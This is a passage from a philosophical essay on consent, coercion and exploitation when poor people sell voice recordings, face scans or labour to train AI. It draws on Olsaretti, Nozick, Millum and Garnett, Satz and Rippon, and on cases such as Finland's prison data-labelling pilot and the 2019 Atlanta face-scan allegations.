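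### Whether voluntariness depends on rights

Olsaretti developed her account against that of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that whether an action is voluntary depends on what limits the person's alternatives. If nature limits them, the action is voluntary. For example, someone who would rather fly unaided but has to walk still walks voluntarily. If other people limit them, it depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did.

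Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each member of the opposite sex is. The top two marry each other, which removes them from everyone else's options, and so on down the list. The last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick argues that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them was entitled to choose someone else. Similarly, he says, someone who must work or starve works voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

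Wertheimer's test of coercion depends on what the buyer will do if the seller refuses, while Nozick's depends on how the seller's options came to be so few. If the woman is poor because someone stole her family's land, she may not be choosing voluntarily even by Nozick's standard, although the company that records her had nothing to do with the theft. So a libertarian cannot call her agreement voluntary without knowing something about how she came to be poor.

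Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, argues that Nozick's account contains "fatal mistakes", and objects that it builds a moral judgement into the definition of voluntariness. Daisy, for example, longs to leave her city but would die in the desert if she tried. Because the desert is a fact of nature, she stays voluntarily by Nozick's test. That is hard to believe, and if the test is wrong about Daisy, it is probably also wrong about the worker who must work or starve.

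The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reply to Nozick. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, Cohen (1995) grants that the law obliges nobody to work for anybody else, but argues that only some people can afford to use that freedom, and the rest are "forced to work for some or other person or group". A housewife in Chennai can turn down Objectways, but if she needs a wage she cannot turn down every employer. In an earlier essay, Cohen pointed out that if being forced depended on a violation of rights, a justly convicted criminal would not be forced to stay in prison. This seems decisive against equating being forced with having one's rights violated, since we can ask whether someone is forced before we ask whether the forcing is justified.

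A forced worker's agreement may still be valid. Cohen's claim is about the worker's position as a whole, and she may validly choose one employer over another. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment For Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, likewise distinguish "coercion as subjection" from coercion that undermines consent.

### The patient who needs surgery

The main objection to using Olsaretti's account as a test of consent is that it would rule out valid consent to life-saving treatment. By Olsaretti's definition, Wertheimer's patient who will die without surgery agrees to it non-voluntarily. If non-voluntary agreement is never valid consent, the surgeon wrongs the patient by saving her life. Janet Radcliffe Richards made the same point about cancer patients who must choose between the disease and unpleasant treatment.

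*Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* quotes her and agrees, but argues that it matters why someone lacks options. Suppose an attacker threatens to kill you unless you give a kidney to his sister. Your options are no better than the cancer patient's, but your consent to the operation is not valid, because another person's coercion has removed your options, whereas the patient has had bad luck. On this view, poverty can directly invalidate consent only when it results from other people's coercive acts or omissions.

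This handles the surgery case, but it has an awkward result for data sellers. Two women might be equally poor, one because of a flood and the other because an official seized her shop. If each sold the same kind of recording for $15, only the first would have validly consented, and the buyer could rarely tell which woman that was.

Olsaretti replies differently, by looking at who sets the terms. Gordon Barnes had put to her the case of a guide who meets a lost traveller in the desert and offers to let her follow him out. Olsaretti agreed that the guide does the traveller no injustice, even though the traveller has no alternative. She contrasted him with a guide who will help only if the traveller signs a contract to work for him at subsistence wages for ten years. The second guide acts unjustly because he sets the terms so that the traveller is forced to accept.

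The surgeon is like the first guide, because the illness determines what the operation involves. He would be like the second if he refused to operate unless the patient also gave him a perpetual licence to her voice. The company in the invented case chose both its price and its licence. It could have paid $40, or asked for a two-year licence instead of a perpetual one. Bornschein doubts that the second guide contributes to the traveller being forced, since he did not get her lost, but he did choose the ten years. A stronger worry is that the reply may be about fairness more than consent, since both travellers lack alternatives and differ only in how harsh their terms are.

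Olsaretti is mainly concerned with when we may hold people responsible for the bad consequences of their choices, and she thinks we may do so only if they chose voluntarily. Someone who accepts this can keep the complaint about consent by saying that the patient's agreement permits the surgeon to cut but does not bind her to every condition he attached. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* is more permissive. It argues that choices in unwelcome circumstances can still be voluntary, even when a patient accepts a trial's conditions only because no other treatment exists, since nearly all voluntary agreements come with conditions. But it allows that some conditions are inappropriate. Follow-up visits serve a trial's purpose, while it is harder to see why a company training a speech recogniser would need a seller's voice for ever.

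Al and colleagues can avoid the objection because a patient who dreads an operation but wants to live would probably stand by her decision on reflection, and so is not alienated from it. This reasoning creates a problem, though, because many poor sellers would also stand by their decisions.

### Prisoners and people in poverty

American research rules already give prisoners extra protection, partly because they have few options. Brown University's guide for researchers, *Prisoners*, explains that they have few chances to make choices, earn money or get medical care. The national commission behind the Belmont Report found that prisoners often joined medical studies to get a competent examination.

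The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Additional duties of the Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved*, requires a review board to compare the advantages of taking part in a study with the prison's living conditions, medical care, food, amenities and opportunities to earn. The board may approve the study only if those advantages are not so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks in the "limited choice environment of the prison". The risks must also be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept, and parole boards must ignore whether a prisoner took part.

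The condition about advantages supports Olsaretti less than it might seem to, because it concerns how well prisoners weigh risks. The condition about outside volunteers is more useful to her because it also protects prisoners who judge well, by ruling out risks that people with more options would refuse. A similar rule for data would allow only terms that people who did not need the money would accept. The woman's $15 licence would fail, since she would refuse it if she were secure. But this stretches the prison rule, which compares risks and does not cover prices.

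A poor person can look for another buyer, whereas a single authority controls almost everything a prisoner can do. But prisons normally provide food and housing, which a poor person may lack. Finland is a useful place to study the effect of these differences.

In April 2022 the Prison and Probation Service of Finland announced a pilot with Metroc, a company that sells data about construction projects. According to the service's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*, four prisons would have 12 workstations where inmates trained a model by answering questions about documents, such as whether one included an approved building permit. A year later, in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*, the service explained that Metroc needed people who read Finnish and that the international platforms had none.

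A prisoner with the nickname Robin gave two reasons for choosing the work: to spend time on something meaningful, and "to get money". Robin told Min (2024), in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers to improve accuracy*, that the pay was at first 3 euros a day and later 4.62. Sessions typically last three hours, which makes the later rate 1.54 euros an hour, the figure that Taylor (2023), in *Long hours and low wages*, also gives. (The prison service passed on and translated Robin's answers, so they are not the best place to look for complaints.)

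That is a tiny wage for Finland. But inmates get the same allowance for other prison work, and Pia Puolakka, who manages the service's digital project, told Min that inmates do not pay for food or housing. AIN.UA's *Finnish Metroc startup uses inmate labor to train AI* (2023) quotes one woman as saying that only three inmates in her prison had picked the computer over sewing or other jobs. An inmate who refused Metroc's work would apparently still have had a bed, meals and, in most cases, another job at the same rate. Inmates who could not do other work for health or security reasons had less choice, and the prison service offered the labelling especially to them.

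On Olsaretti's account, Robin, like Wendy behind her fence, probably acts voluntarily in labeling building permits. A woman outside prison who sells her voice to buy food does not, because she is in a position like Daisy's in the desert. If poverty undermines consent, it does so because people have to say yes to meet their basic needs, and whether they are confined is a poor guide to whether they face that pressure.

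The Finnish scheme has other protections. Tuukka Lehtiniemi, who studies it at the University of Helsinki, argues in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?* that prison rules would stop a company from giving inmates the traumatic material that data workers elsewhere have had to label. Oğuz Alyanak of Fairwork, an Oxford Internet Institute project on working conditions, would not comment on the Finnish case but warned that strict regulation can also hide workplace problems from the public. Robin also gives up less than someone who sells their voice, because Robin is selling labour on other people's documents.

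### What the price of $40 shows

The woman's need lowers her minimum price from $40 to just over $5, but this gap alone does not show that she is unfree. Almost anyone will sell for less as their savings run down. A millionaire would refuse wages that most people are glad to get, but that does not mean everyone who accepts those wages is forced to.

But $40 is what she would ask if she could only just cover her basic needs, not if she were rich. If her casual work paid $8 a day instead of $5, she would turn down the $15. She accepts because she is $3 a day short, and Olsaretti's definition depends on why a person accepts, so by that definition her agreement is non-voluntary. At $45 it would be voluntary, because she would sell at that price even if her basic needs were covered.

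Higher pay can therefore make an agreement voluntary on Olsaretti's account but involuntary on that of Al and colleagues. Suppose a man with a comfortable income hates the idea of a synthetic copy of his voice, but is offered $50,000 for the same licence. Al and colleagues would worry that he cannot resist. Olsaretti would say that he accepts voluntarily, since he could refuse and still have everything he needs.

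A defender of payment will answer that the woman's need gives her a good reason to take $15. It does, but that does not show that her choice is free, since someone who hands a mugger his wallet also has a good reason. The defender can correctly reply that the mugger violates a right and the company does not. The two sides are then disagreeing again about whether voluntariness depends on rights. The $40 cannot settle that, because it shows that she acts from need but not that acting from need invalidates consent.

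Bornschein argues that if agreements like hers did not bind, courts could not enforce contracts with extremely poor people, or even between them. Lending to them or buying from them would then be riskier, which would make it much harder for them to escape poverty. The company might well record someone better off instead, and the woman would be back to $5.

Bornschein notes, however, that a worker who can quit at any time has not bound herself to much, even if she took the job non-voluntarily. Only her employer has an obligation, which is to pay her for the work she has done. The same is true of much data work paid by the hour. If Sriramyachandra, the housewife in Chennai, can stop filming herself whenever she likes, declaring her agreement void would not help her and might cost her wages she has already earned. The perpetual licence is different because it binds the woman long after she has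 spent the $15. A court could enforce her right to the money and still let her end the licence later. Buyers would probably pay less for a licence she could end, but they would still have a reason to buy one.

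## The case that the consent is valid but the bargain is wrong

The third position holds that the woman validly consents to the $15 licence, but that the company still wrongs her by taking advantage of her need so that it can get the licence cheaply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) calls this kind of exploitation mutually beneficial because it leaves both sides better off than before. In its example, a hiker lost in the desert has to pay a seller $1,000 for water. The hiker would rather lose $1,000 than die, so the sale harms him only by comparison with a fair sale. To show that the seller exploits him, a critic has to say what a fair sale would have been.

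### How the gain is split

The woman will take anything above $5 and the company will pay up to $60, so the deal creates a gain of $55 to share. At $15, she gets $10 of it and the company gets $45. An even split would give each $27.50, which puts the price at $32.50.

That calculation takes her need as given. If she were secure, her minimum would be $40, leaving only $20 to share, and an even split would put the price at $50.

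Bargaining theory does not always lead to an even split, though an even split is intuitive. The mathematician John Nash's solution is the price at which the product of the two parties' gains is largest. If every dollar is worth the same to both parties, that price is $32.50. But the first few dollars usually matter most to someone who is short of money. Suppose each dollar between $5 and $8 is worth ten times as much to the woman as any later dollar. At any price *p* of $8 or more, her gain is then *p* + 22 and the company's is 60 − *p*, and the product is largest when *p* is $19. Nash's solution describes what rational bargainers would agree on, and here she gets less because she is poor.

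The desert sale raises a problem for any rule that judges exploitation by how the gain is split. If the hiker values his life at $1 million, he gets 99.9% of the gain, so he would seem to be exploiting the water seller. The woman, too, would seem to get the better deal if each of those $3 were worth twenty times as much to her as a later dollar, because her gain at $15 would then be 67 to the company's 45. So a lopsided split cannot be what makes a bargain exploitative, at least when the gains include relief from desperate need.

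### Which price is fair

Wertheimer's test clears the company of coercion, but he thought a deal could be exploitative without being coercive. He proposed that a fair price is what a competitive market would produce if neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerabilities. It is unclear what this implies for the woman. If hundreds of people in her town would also record for a little over $5, competition among them could keep the price well below $15. Their poverty might not count as a special vulnerability, because they all share it.

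John Locke made a similar distinction in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could justly sell corn at a higher price in a town close to famine, if that was the going rate there and people could afford it. But it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. By Locke's standard, a company that pays everyone in Chennai the local rate for film of housework does not exploit any of them, but it would exploit a housewife if it offered her less because it had heard that her rent was overdue.

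Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder argue for another standard, that people who deal with someone in need should make sure the deal covers her basic needs. The woman needs $8 and gets $15, so the company meets that standard for the day. But its licence is perpetual, and the standard doesn't specify how many days of her needs the payment should cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about someone who buys a single apple from a poor stallholder.

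Hillel Steiner argues that a buyer exploits a seller when an earlier injustice lets the buyer gain more, and makes the seller gain less, than they otherwise would. If the woman is poor because an official seized her shop, her $15 should be compared with the price she would have got if she still had the shop, perhaps $50. If she is poor because of a flood, paying her $15 is not exploitation on his account, however much more the company could have paid.

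Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who defends sweatshops, rejects the view that exploiting people means profiting from an injustice done to them. In his view, a rescuer who demands everything a stranded traveller owns exploits him even if the traveller was stranded by his own bad planning. A builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down profits from an injustice but doesn't exploit the owner.

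The builder charges the victim what he would charge anyone, whereas the company pays the woman $15 for something it could not buy from her for less than $40 if she were secure. This suggests testing a bargain by whether the buyer gets better terms because the seller is in need, whatever caused the need. By that test, $50 is a better standard than $32.50, since at $32.50 the company still pays less than she would accept if her needs were met. But any price from $40 up would pass, so the test gives no reason to insist on an even split above that. It is also hard to apply, because a buyer rarely knows what a seller would ask if she were secure.

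### The non-worseness claim

The company did not have to record the woman. If it hadn't, she would have earned $5 that day, less than she needed, and few people would have blamed the company. How can it be worse to record her and leave her $10 better off?

Wertheimer called the thought behind this question the non-worseness claim. It holds that dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than not dealing with them if three things are true:

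- The buyer has a right not to deal with the seller.
- The deal is consensual and benefits both sides.
- The deal does not harm anyone else.

*Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) points out that the claim is appealing but conflicts with the view that much sweatshop labour is wrongful exploitation. According to Barnes's *Exploitation as a Path to Development* (2013), defenders of sweatshops use the claim because it conflicts with that view.

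Zwolinski accepts the claim in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Which is Worse*. He argues that sweatshops do something for desperately poor people, while most of their critics do nothing. He acknowledges that this may show that neglect is worse than people think, not that exploitation is better. He also limits his argument to employers who did not cause their workers' need, so a company that helped force farmers off their land could not defend itself by saying its wages were better than nothing.

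Wertheimer himself doubted the claim and offered a counterexample. A man is free not to marry his girlfriend, but he proposes on condition that she accept an unfair division of money, housework and childcare. She would rather marry him on those terms than not at all. Wertheimer thought it reasonable to say that the man acts worse by marrying her on those terms than by not marrying her. Zwolinski sees the appeal of this view but suspects that it depends on something special about close relationships. If so, the counterexample may not apply to selling a voice recording to a company, which is not much like a marriage. Zwolinski also notes that the example leaves out why her life without the marriage would be so bad.

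A different counterexample avoids this problem. Suppose an employer who need not hire anyone takes on two people for the same job and pays one less because of his religion. He accepts because the lower wage is better than no job. The employer still wrongs him, although she could have left both unemployed. Many writers on exploitation think the duty to deal fairly also applies only to people who choose to deal. On this view, the company may ignore the woman, but if it buys from her, it must pay a fair price.

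Steiner and Sample can add that the company profits from whatever injustice made her poor, while a company that stays away does not. This explains why the $15 might be unfair. It explains less convincingly why $15 is worse than nothing, because a woman whom every buyer avoids is left as poor as the injustice made her.

The non-worseness claim is strongest when the buyer cannot afford a fair price. Suppose a small start-up values the recording at only $30. A secure seller would want at least $40, so a start-up held to that minimum would not buy. If it paid the woman $28 instead, she would be $23 better off than without the deal, and it would be odd to tell the start-up not to buy for her sake. The company in the invented case could pay $45 and still gain $15, so it does not have this excuse. The complaint against it is that it chose to pay $15 when it could have paid $45, and showing that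 $15 is better for her than no deal does not answer that complaint.

People may also accept the claim because they fear what would follow from rejecting it. If low offers are wrong, perhaps someone should stop them, and the sellers would then lose the money. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, David Faraci defends the "Reasonable View", on which an employer can be wrong to pay exploitative wages even though outsiders should not prevent the arrangement. On this view, the company should have paid the woman more, but a government that banned the sale might not help her.

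### Whether her consent settles the price

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, attacks the third position more directly. He grants that an unfair price is wrong unless something makes it permissible, but argues that valid consent does so. If the woman's consent is valid, she has given up her claim to a better price. If it is not valid, the main wrong is whatever invalidated it, not the low price.

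His argument starts from what people may do with their own property and labour. He once considered selling a neighbour an old smartwatch for $20, though it would have sold online for about $75, and in the end he gave it to her. Nobody thinks she wronged him by taking it. If an owner can validly sell a watch for $75 or give it away, he asks, why can't the owner validly sell it for any price in between? He thinks the same is true of labour. People can also consent to deals that harm them, like buying cigarettes, so it would be strange if they could not consent to unfair deals that help them.

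The watch sale differs from the voice recording because Ferguson wanted his neighbour to have a bargain, while the woman would gladly have taken more. He replies that this difference exists only in the seller's mind. If it mattered, two people could sell on identical terms, both validly consenting, and the buyer would wrong only the one who had secretly hoped for more. Whether buyers acted wrongly would then often be a matter of luck.

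That reply works for a buyer who cannot tell whether the seller is doing a favour or accepting a low price out of need. The company can tell, because a stranger who needs rent money is not doing it a favour. The watch example also differs in who set the price. Ferguson chose $20 himself and could have asked for $75, whereas the woman could only accept the company's $15 or go without the money. She agreed to be recorded for $15, but it is less clear that she agreed to release the company from a duty to pay fairly, since she never had a chance to hold it to that duty.

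Ferguson's best example is a tenured academic who takes a badly paid side job to fund her photography. She understands the terms and has a good salary, so it is hard to see what complaint she has. But she could easily have held out for more. If the woman has a complaint that the academic lacks, it must be because the woman could not hold out. Defenders of the third position therefore have to explain why the woman's need affects the fairness of the deal but not the validity of her consent.

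### Coercion as subjection

Millum and Garnett offer an explanation of this kind. In *How Payment For Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, they accept Wertheimer's test for what they call consent-undermining coercion, and agree that a genuine offer never meets it. But they argue that an offer can still do a particular kind of harm, by making someone serve purposes that are not her own. They call this coercion as subjection. One person, B, has been subjected to the will of another, A, if three conditions hold:

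1. B acts because it is her only way to avoid something she considers unacceptably bad.
2. A has got B to act by helping to make it true that this is her only way to avoid it.
3. A's motives are not all ones that also effectively move B.

The first condition excludes people with decent options. Millum and Garnett describe an American study that infects healthy volunteers with influenza and pays them $5,000. Most volunteers are likely to be students. Without the money, they might have to take on more debt, but they would not find that unacceptable. The second condition excludes bad luck, so a storm that forces someone to cancel a boat trip does not subject him to anyone's will. The third excludes charity. Someone who gives a desperate person money to help her shares her aim in taking it. If the giver also wants to impress a friend, he subjects her to his will to a small degree.

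The woman in the invented case meets all three conditions. She records because otherwise she cannot cover her basic needs. The company's offer makes recording her one way to cover them. She wants the $15, while the company wants her voice. (Both sides want money, but each wants it for itself, so they do not share an aim.)

On this account, a large payment is no more coercive than a small one, because coercion depends on how bad things would be if she refused. Millum and Garnett think poor participants should often get more, to compensate them for the subjection. On Olsaretti's account, by contrast, paying the woman $45 would make her choice voluntary.

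Benefits can compensate a person for being subjected to someone else's will, because subjection is a harm that they can outweigh. In one example, researchers give free HIV treatment to patients who cannot get it elsewhere, and use the patients' samples and records to study immune disorders. A patient who doesn't care about the research must contribute to it or go without treatment that would save his life. He is subjected to the researchers' will, but the study is plainly permissible and probably admirable.

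Millum and Garnett suggest that researchers could respond by recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives, recruiting people who share the study's aims, or making sure that participants benefit amply. The first would spare the woman from subjection but leave her with $5. The second might suit someone who records a minority language because she wants speech software to work for her community. The third is a reason to pay well above $15.

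Subjection often accompanies exploitation but can occur without it. If the recording were worth only $16 to a struggling charity, paying $15 would hardly be taking unfair advantage, since the charity would gain only a dollar. But the woman would still be serving someone else's purposes because she needed the money too badly to refuse.

### Objections to the idea of subjection

The bioethicist Christine Grady doubted the second condition. A researcher who offers someone a new option has not closed off any others, so it is odd to say that he helped make that option her only way out. Millum and Garnett (2020), in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, answer that he does this by making an offer better than anything else she has. Before the company arrived, the woman had no way to cover her needs. Now she can cover them, but only by serving the company's purposes. This makes the condition so easy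 to meet that almost any employer who offers a living wage to someone with no other prospects would meet it too.

Grady also worried that a second kind of coercion would "muddy the waters" for ethics boards, which already confuse coercion with undue influence. Millum and Garnett reply that the distinction helps boards work out what is troubling them. The distinction does correct at least one mistake. A board that cuts the payment to reduce coercion makes participants poorer and leaves them just as subjected as before.

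Alex John London thinks Millum and Garnett concede too much to the defenders of payment. In *Freedom From Subjection to the Will of Others* (2019), he argues that if people have a right to autonomy, it may include a right not to be made a tool of someone else's purposes. An offer that subjected someone would then violate her rights, and so count as coercion even on the standard account. He adds that consent has to be free as well as informed, so if subjection is a kind of unfreedom, as Millum and Garnett say, it should compromise consent whether or not it violates a right.

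Millum and Garnett answer both points with the HIV study. If subjection violated a right in the relevant sense, or always undermined consent, the researchers could not permissibly treat those patients. Millum and Garnett add that hardly any decision is perfectly autonomous, so a theory of consent has to specify which imperfections matter. The example shows that subjection does not always invalidate consent, but it leaves open that subjection sometimes does, and they allow that it may in some egregious cases. The patients also get life-saving treatment and give up little, whereas the woman gains $10 and permanently gives up control of her voice, so the HIV study is less informative about her case.

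London's remaining argument is that a just society should not rely on a system that routinely puts poor people in this position, even if each participant is paid well enough. He would keep incentives low so that people join studies for the medical benefit or the common good. But a seller of data usually has no medical benefit to gain, so low pay would remove her main reason to take part. London also doubts that calling participation "work" helps, because researchers pay for access to a person, not for skill or judgement. This objection applies better to someone who sells a scan of her face than to someone who writes difficult questions for a chemistry model.

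Danielle Wenner made the related complaint that ample compensation licenses the rich to dominate the poor. Millum and Garnett agree that society should remove the poverty that makes subjection possible. But they think researchers still have to decide what to do in the meantime, and that those who go ahead should at least pay generously.

### The Atlanta face scans of 2019

A 2019 case shows why it matters which wrong is at issue. Google hired contractors through the staffing agency Randstad to scan volunteers' faces for software that would unlock its new phone. It wanted a range of skin tones because facial recognition often worked badly on dark skin. Kahn (2019), in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?*, noted the irony that companies run into ethical trouble even when they collect data to correct bias.

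Volunteers got $5 gift cards. According to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019), an unnamed former worker told the New York Daily News that Randstad had sent contractors to Atlanta to focus on black homeless people, and that homeless people were less likely to talk to the media. A second contractor said they were told to look for homeless people and university students in California, because the gift cards would probably appeal to them. Several workers said Randstad managers had urged them to rush people through consent forms and say the phone was not recording.

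Most of the key sources were anonymous, as DiversityInc pointed out, and Randstad did not respond to the Times. Google suspended the research and investigated. In a statement that the television station WTSP published in full, Google said the contractor had not followed its training, scripts and rules for studies with volunteers. Google did not say which of the allegations were true. It moved the work to its own sites.

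If contractors told people that the phone was not recording, those people did not validly consent to a face scan. This applies equally to a well-off student and someone sleeping on the street, and a $500 card would not have changed it. Need may have made some people easier to rush, but the deception alone invalidates the consent. Ferguson's analysis fits this part of the case well because he treats fraud as the main wrong wherever it occurs.

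If the contractors had told everyone the truth, a homeless man who took the card to buy food would probably meet Millum and Garnett's conditions, while a student who took it to buy coffee would not. They think that cards for things like cinema tickets rarely raise the problem, but that vouchers for food might. Knowing what the scans were for could even have reduced the subjection, because a black volunteer might well want phones to recognise black faces, an aim that someone who did not know the phone was recording could not share.

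It is harder to show that the $5 was exploitative. If students who could cover their basic needs took the same card for the same scan, Google was not getting a lower price because homeless people were desperate. A scan might have been worth far more than $5 to Google, but that objection would apply equally to everyone who was scanned.

The most troubling allegation about Atlanta is that Randstad chose homeless people because they were less likely to speak to reporters. If this is true, Randstad used their vulnerability to avoid scrutiny. Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, wrote to Google that the possible exploitation of the city's most vulnerable people was "profoundly alarming". Paying them $50 each would have answered a complaint about the split, but it would not have made them more likely to be heard if something went wrong.

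## The case for barring or limiting such sales

Stopping the sale would send the woman back to $5, so the law should not necessarily stop it even if the company wrongs her by paying only $15. People who want the law to step in therefore usually point to how a market in such sales affects sellers and everyone else, rather than to a single deal. Some favour a ban, like Brazil's ban on paying people for iris scans. Others would restrict the price or the terms.

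### Four marks of a harmful market

The philosopher Debra Satz, in *Noxious Markets* (2010), asks why people who like markets in general object to markets in kidneys, child labour or toxic waste. Some philosophers answer that money corrupts the meaning of certain goods. Satz disagrees. She thinks a market in anything can become noxious if it has one or more of four marks to a high degree:

- Weak agency: people know too little about what they are trading, or someone else trades on their behalf.
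- Vulnerability: one side is desperate, or needs the deal far more than the other.
- Extreme harm to individuals: the market leaves someone destitute, or without a minimum of well-being or control over their own life.
- Extreme harm to society: the market undermines people's ability to deal with each other as equals.

Weak agency is a serious concern when someone sells their voice under a perpetual licence. Satz thinks poor information is most likely to do serious harm when a deal takes a long time to complete, because people find it hard to predict what they will want later. Her example is a woman who has never been pregnant and agrees to bear a child for someone else. A perpetual licence is never completed. The seller in the invented case understands its terms, but neither she nor the company knows who will hold it in twenty years or what software will then be able to do with an hour of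 speech. Satz accepts that risky contracts can bind people. But if a contract turns out terribly for a seller who could not have known what she was agreeing to, her agreement is a weaker reason for enforcing it.

The score for vulnerability depends on the seller. Satz worries about a desperately poor person who sells at a "fire sale price" that nobody with a decent alternative would accept, even if the sale leaves him better off. The woman's $15 is such a price, since she would refuse anything under $40 if she were secure. Victoria Lynn Carroll, an American voiceover artist, is much better placed. She spent about a day recording for each of two AI clones of her voice and now earns over $4,500 a month in commission, according to *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026).

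Harm to individuals is harder to assess. The woman may never be harmed, but someone who lives by their voice could lose a great deal. Shen Anyu, a 31-year-old in China, worked in online customer service, a bar and an internet café before he found he could support himself as a voice actor. Lai and Zhang (2026), in *AI“偷”走我的声音* ("AI 'stole' my voice"), report that a platform offered him a single payment for the right to use his voice in AI. AI copies had already cut his income sharply, and he considered accepting, but his wife objected strongly. He now thinks a sale would have put countless copies of his voice on the market and left him with no work.

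Satz's clearest example of a market that harms society is the sale of votes. The economist James Tobin remarked that any good graduate student could prove that such sales benefit both sides, yet a market in votes would give the rich power over the poor. Buying a stranger's voice gives a company no comparable power over other citizens. The market in voices would rate as very harmful to society only if it seriously harmed people who never sold anything.

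Satz suggests better information where agency is weak, and more income or other sources of supply where people are vulnerable. She thinks regulation is often the best response, and would ban a market mainly when it threatens people's equal standing. Her test therefore counts against a perpetual licence that someone sells for $15 because they need to eat, but it does not yet justify a ban on selling voices.

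### When an option becomes a demand

In *Imposing options on people in poverty*, Rippon (2014) argues for a ban on kidney sales without assuming that poor people choose badly. He grants that a poor person who sells may be right that selling is her best option. But she may also be right to wish she had never had the option, because she could be worst off if she can sell and refuses, better off if she can sell and does, and best off if she cannot sell at all.

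Having an extra option can expose people to threats and pressure. Rippon imagines a cashier working overnight at a rural filling station, who is better off without a key to the safe because a robber gains nothing by threatening him. Similarly, nobody today can blame a tenant for failing to sell a kidney to pay the rent. If kidney sales were legal and common, her landlord could blame her, and a welfare office might ask why she needs public money when she has something to sell.

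Rippon's evidence comes from Chennai. In a survey of about 300 people who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier, 96% had done so to pay off debts. They had received about $1,000 on average, and three-quarters were still in debt. The survey shows that debtors sell kidneys, but not that the option to sell made their creditors more demanding. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen provides more relevant evidence. After fieldwork in the city, he suggested that moneylenders may call in debts more aggressively in areas where many people have sold kidneys. If so, some sellers faced a debt crisis that they would have avoided if nobody had been able to sell a kidney.

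Similarly, some Chinese actors say they had to hand over voice recordings and detailed data on their likeness to keep getting work, and then lost the work anyway, according to gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Producers could not have made that demand if the law had stopped them from acquiring the data. Satz gives a related argument against letting ship passengers give up their place in a lifeboat for a cheaper ticket, because employers could then insist that their staff travel on those tickets.

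But people can come under pressure to sell almost anything. *When is forced organ selfishness good for you?*, a reply to Rippon, asks whether the number of things we can already sell happens to be exactly right. Rippon anticipates this objection and gives two reasons why organs are special. People care deeply about being able to refuse physical intrusions into their bodies, and losing a kidney carries a risk of death of about 1 in 3,000.

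Neither reason fits a voice recording well. An hour at a microphone involves no physical intrusion and no danger at the time. The first reason could extend to a digital replica, which lets strangers make a person appear to say things they never said, but it would be hard to extend to film of hands folding a towel.

Rippon also thinks regulation cannot fix a kidney market. In *Organ markets and harms*, a reply to his critics, he argues that few people would sell a kidney to buy luxuries. A market that removed all pressure to sell would therefore attract few sellers, while offering payment would put off some people who would have donated for free. Voices are different, because people who can pay their rent do sell recordings of themselves. The woman in the invented case would sell for $45 even if she were financially secure. A law could therefore protect poor sellers and still leave developers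 with people to record.

In one respect, a ban is easier to defend for voices than for kidneys. In *Organ sales and paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin accepts that an added option can harm the person who gets it, but he opposes banning organ sales. One of his reasons is that saving lives matters more than sparing people pressure to sell. A company buying speech to train AI can rarely argue that lives depend on it.

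A ban is more likely to help a person when others demand recordings from her than when they demand money. Kirubakaran, the factory worker in Karur, says she was told to wear a camera. If nobody could buy such footage, her employer would have little reason to ask for it. But a tenant who films her housework to pay rent would still owe the rent after a ban and would have one fewer way to earn it.

### Taking away the best option

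The tenant's problem is central to the work of the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards. Her essay *Organs for sale* (1996) describes a young Turkish father who wanted to sell a kidney to pay for his daughter's hospital treatment. A ban would leave him with something he considered even worse than losing the kidney. Radcliffe Richards accepts that poverty can be said to coerce people like him, because it narrows their options. But she argues that the way to remove that coercion is to widen their options, and a ban narrows them further. She compares a ban to ending the misery of slums by bulldozing them. If nobody is willing or able to remove the poverty, she would have strict controls on the trade.

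She also points out that many arguments against selling an organ apply equally to giving one away. If poor people cannot understand the risks of selling a kidney, they cannot understand the risks of donating one either. If a perpetual licence is too dangerous for the woman to sell, it is too dangerous for a volunteer to grant for free. A critic who objects only to the sale has to explain what difference payment makes. Rippon can point to pressure from creditors, who have no reason to demand that a debtor give her voice away.

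In *Not a Defence of Organ Markets*, Radcliffe Richards replies to readers who took her for a supporter of such markets that she has no fixed views about policy and finds the sale of organs by living people horrible. She opposes adopting a total ban as a principle before anyone has compared the alternatives. Most supporters of a ban also believe that adults may judge their own interests and that it is bad to reduce the choices of people who have few, so she argues that they have to justify the ban. She allows that a ban could still be the best policy at a particular time and place.

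She was answering Koplin and Selgelid (2019), who argued in *Kidney Sales and the Burden of Proof* that her method makes it harder to work out what there is most reason to do, all things considered. Their objection is weaker for voice data, because the market already exists in many places and it is reasonable to ask anyone who wants to close it to explain why.

Rippon thinks that selling something does not show that the seller wants the sale to be allowed. Many drivers park illegally, but that is no evidence that they want to abolish parking restrictions. People who sold kidneys on the black market thought selling was their best option, but may still have wished that nobody had that option. He also thinks that if the people at risk considered the harm and decided to accept it, everyone else should listen to them. This seems right, but it makes a ban harder to defend where sellers speak up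 for the work. Sriramyachandra, the housewife in Chennai who asked who else would pay her 250 rupees an hour for housework, does not seem to want a ban.

### People who did not sell

The presumption that Radcliffe Richards defends covers exchanges that harm no one else. Data sales often affect other people.

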